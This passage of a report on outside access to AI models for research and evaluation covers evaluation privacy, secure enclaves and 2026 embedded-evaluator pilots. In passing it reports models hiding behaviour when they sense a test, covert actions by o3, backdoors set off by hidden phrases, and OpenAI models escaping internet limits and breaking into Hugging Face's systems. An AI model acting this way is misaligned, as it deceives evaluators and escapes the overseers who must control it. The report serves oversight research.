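Methods may be immature partly because researchers lack access to large models on which to develop them. A review of 184 interpretability papers by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues offers some evidence. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available for at least part of that time, so secrecy can't be the only obstacle. The team suggests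 that the cost and difficulty of running large models is another.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for running remote experiments on open-weight models. It keeps one copy of a large model loaded for many researchers to use, so they don't each have to set up their own. In the NDIF team's tests, this saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

NDIF lets researchers work on a model's internals without holding its weights, but in its present form it would not keep a private model secret. Users can request activations, and they start by downloading a skeleton of the model containing its structure but not its weights. The skeleton alone would reveal a private model's architecture. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, but they did not test it against someone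 trying to steal a model.

Anthropic had already built a comparable tool, Garçon, which lets its own researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster, so such a tool is technically feasible for private models. But Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, which is acceptable for employees but much riskier for outside researchers.

### When the company can watch the evaluator

All these safeguards protect the company. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Michael Osborne argue that evaluators need protection too, because a company that runs the API can see everything an evaluator sends. Some companies promise certain customers that they won't store requests, but it isn't clear that evaluators get this promise or could check that the company keeps it.

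A test loses its value if its questions end up in a model's training data. For this reason, the people behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions, whose leak would do less harm than that of their fully secret set. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. And a company that knows how an evaluator will score its model can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and changed their behaviour. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

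They define the problem with sets. Let P(owner) be what the model's owner knows and wants to keep from the evaluator, and let R(evaluator) be what the evaluator needs from the owner. P(evaluator) and R(owner) are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

In words, the evaluator needs something that the owner guards, and the owner needs something that the evaluator guards.

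Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about biological weapons and wants to read the model's activations as it answers, in case it is hiding what it knows. The activations belong to R(evaluator), and also to P(owner) because they could help someone reconstruct the model. The model's owner wants to be sure that the evaluator is running the agreed test and not trying to extract the weights. The simplest way to check is to read the prompts, which contain the secret questions. The questions are therefore in both P(evaluator) and R(owner), so neither overlap is empty.

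If the evaluator needed only the model's answers, the first overlap would disappear, but the company would still see the questions. This second overlap is easier to remove than it looks, because the company needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the rules, not the questions themselves. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information. If someone or something else can provide that assurance, the questions can stay secret.

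One candidate is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography could remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. However, the existing work on audits protected only the model, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no way to prove that a company isn't recording the prompts sent to its API.

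Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the company can make the evaluation worse. After one outside audit of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that independence may be worth some loss of efficiency. This reply is reasonable for a test that a company could game, but less so for an exploratory search, which may have no fixed questions to protect.

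The remaining remedy, secure hardware, has advanced furthest. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides can check before they send in anything secret.

In a 2024 trial, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an enclave to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Nothing in the trial was really secret, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The method also required showing the evaluator the model's architecture.

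Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, later used real secrets, putting Google DeepMind's private model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Staff at AVERI, an independent auditing organisation, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. The design also lets each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.

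The pilot fell short of this design. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google a good deal, even though the enclave was meant to hide AVERI's questions from Google.

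The model also ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that extending the protection to several chips may not be very hard, but that it is unclear how well current chips would withstand a determined attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is positive about secure infrastructure for auditing but notes a gap between what is possible and what is in use.

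The pilot gave AVERI only the model's answers, so it did not settle how to protect both sides when an evaluator needs access to the model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes adding an interface to the enclave that would return measurements of a model's internal workings without revealing its parameters, with limits on how much information could leave. The secure hardware for this exists, but the interface is only a design.

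## How the report was received, and how access had changed by 2026

Governance researchers were the main users of the 2023 report, as a source on what access outsiders need and for its list of access types. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, cite it in their January 2026 taxonomy where they explain structured access. They also cite it for narrower points, such as the claim that outsiders can interpret a company's test results more accurately if they control the sampling settings.

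Many of these readers had worked with Bucknall or Trager, who wrote the report. Bucknall co-wrote the 2024 position paper on model access, and both men worked on the paper about mutual privacy. Neither took part in the January 2026 taxonomy, but Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, had already written with Bucknall, and another co-author worked at GovAI. David Bau, who leads the NDIF team that built some of what the report had found missing, was a co-author of Bucknall's in 2024. The citations therefore show that a small field found the report useful, but they are weaker evidence that its findings are right.

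### Whether sampling is enough

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which Bucknall co-authored a few months later, seems to contradict this. It argues that auditors need much more than the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but an auditor who wants to show that a model won't do something has to worry about all the prompts nobody tried. If a fault appears on one prompt in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Random prompts will practically never find a backdoor, which is a fault set off by a particular hidden phrase.

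Casper and colleagues give this reason first, and also argue that black-box access prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and an auditor can't tell how safe the model would be without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also game the test.

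Deeper access makes the search less haphazard. With gradients, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in normal use. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Without it, an auditor may find a problem but be unable to trace it to one of the developer's decisions.

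To protect the weights, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. In principle this allows every technique that full white-box access allows, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning. Copying is difficult to prevent because activations can reveal the weights, so a company would have to restrict or monitor what auditors take away. Casper and colleagues suggest combining technical controls with secure rooms and legal agreements, as other industries do.

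Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They point out that an auditor who gets a bad answer can be certain the system produced it, whereas evidence from a system's code or training data is less conclusive. Black-box tests are also cheaper, expose no trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes how it builds the model.

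They decide how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of a model's answers to a certain kind of prompt to be harmful, the auditor sends 1,000 such prompts, and the test uses the conventional 5% error rate. If the legal presumption is that the model complies, the auditor needs at least 16 harmful answers to show that it doesn't. If the presumption is that the model doesn't comply, the company can show that it does only if there are four or fewer. A model that gives seven harmful answers therefore passes only under the first presumption.

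Once regulators have set the presumption and the tolerable error rates, deciding what evidence an auditor needs is a statistical problem. Cen and Alur accept that outputs alone sometimes won't provide that evidence. For example, black-box tests can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Both papers therefore treat black-box access as the minimum, and they disagree mostly about how often auditors should get more. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to every system. That reasoning is more persuasive for the hiring software in their case study than for a handful of frontier models, each of which could justify its own audit.

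All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, disputes this assumption in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which discusses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, sending it more prompts makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

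Apollo and OpenAI had edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3 to measure how reasoning about being tested affected its behavior. When they removed such reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

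Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company can suppress a model's test awareness by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

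The o3 experiment is good evidence that ordinary sampling can mislead, but it required control over the model's written reasoning, not its internals. The case for access to activations rests more on the Mythos Preview figures. These depend on Anthropic's tools for interpreting activations, which could be wrong in either direction, and outsiders can't check the figures without the same access. Apollo also has an interest in the matter, since its business is evaluating frontier models. Still, Bucknall and Trager had warned that sampling might not be enough for future models, and this is a concrete way it could fail.

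### The case for downloadable weights

Every arrangement described so far needs a company's consent, but researchers can study an open-weight model's activations without permission, publish whatever they find, and keep the model files available so that others can repeat the work years later. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that widely available weights speed up scientific progress and increase transparency, among other benefits.

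Critics of open weights usually reply that developers can't recall weights once they have released them, or monitor how people use them. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and list both among the distinctive properties of open models, but they argue that critics should measure marginal risk, which is the harm open weights add beyond what people could already cause with other technology. They found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. That was a reasonable complaint in 2024, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small, and models have become far more capable since.

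Some questions also can't be answered by studying open-weight models. Companies keep their strongest models private, and results from a weaker open model may not apply to them. Researchers also can't learn from an open model whether a company's staff noticed when the company's own AI agents misbehaved. To study these questions, outsiders still depend on what companies let them see.

### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

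The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It also sets a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, appropriate access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code doesn't specify what these involve. They therefore propose three levels of access.

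| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result | More innovative |

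The levels differ greatly in the information column. At the minimal level, a company might tell evaluators which topics it excluded from the training data and say only whether its internal tests agreed with theirs. At the comprehensive level, evaluators could query the training data and read full reports of the internal tests, including transcripts.

The match with the Code is the team's interpretation, and a company could argue for a different one. Apollo Research wants governments to make clear that state-of-the-art access includes activations. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, reading some activations falls under grey-box access, so Apollo's minimum is closer to AL2 than its term "white-box" suggests. Altering activations to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested would fall under AL3.

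Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time evaluators can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But a longer testing period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026 the argument had moved beyond access to models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper published that September, recommend that companies give independent evaluators access to their offices, systems, staff and documents, much like employees' access. They recommend this partly because OpenAI models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo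 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

Companies had already tried smaller versions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

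Charnock, Williams and colleagues want a more permanent arrangement, in which evaluators would work continuously with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them. Serious problems that it failed to fix would go to its board or another oversight body. The main objection is that evaluators working inside an office see secrets they weren't looking for. The team suggests supervising them, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

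In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon set out its own terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the terms consisted of four areas and seven principles, and that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

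Anthropic acted first. On 16 October, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) that METR's researchers would have employee-level access to the company's internal systems for safety reviews. It is unclear what formal say Anthropic has over what they publish, but METR has released an assessment, uncomfortable for the company, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

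OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, whose terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, and conversations with some researchers |
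| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Problems that arise during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |

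Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people to OpenAI for four months and that it planned two public reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

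Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, has editorial control over its report, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but it will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's.

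Goodfire's work comes closest to what the 2023 research API left out, because it concerns a frontier model's internals. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work.

The pilots give a few specialist organisations access to answer questions agreed with the company. They do little for university researchers with their own questions, who still have to use the commercial API or an open-weight model. So companies have made more progress on the deep tier of Bucknall and Trager's differentiated access than on the broad tier.

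### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI announced the programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who wasn't on an approved list. Von Arx was concerned because employees are the people who tell evaluators what the evaluations have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

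In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that this was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He also accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks were still going on. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

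Chen's reference to initial access leaves room for OpenAI to widen it later. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the access is narrower than what OpenAI promised in November, which was selected models, in the plural, for the first stage alone. It would also be too narrow for Apollo to check one of the claims it is supposed to assess, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because records from part of one model's training can't show that. Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" in a memo.

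In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Apollo's right to describe the limits publicly offers some protection, because it can contradict OpenAI if the company presents a narrow assessment as a broad one. But that right doesn't give Apollo the missing records, which the two sides were still negotiating over on 5 December.
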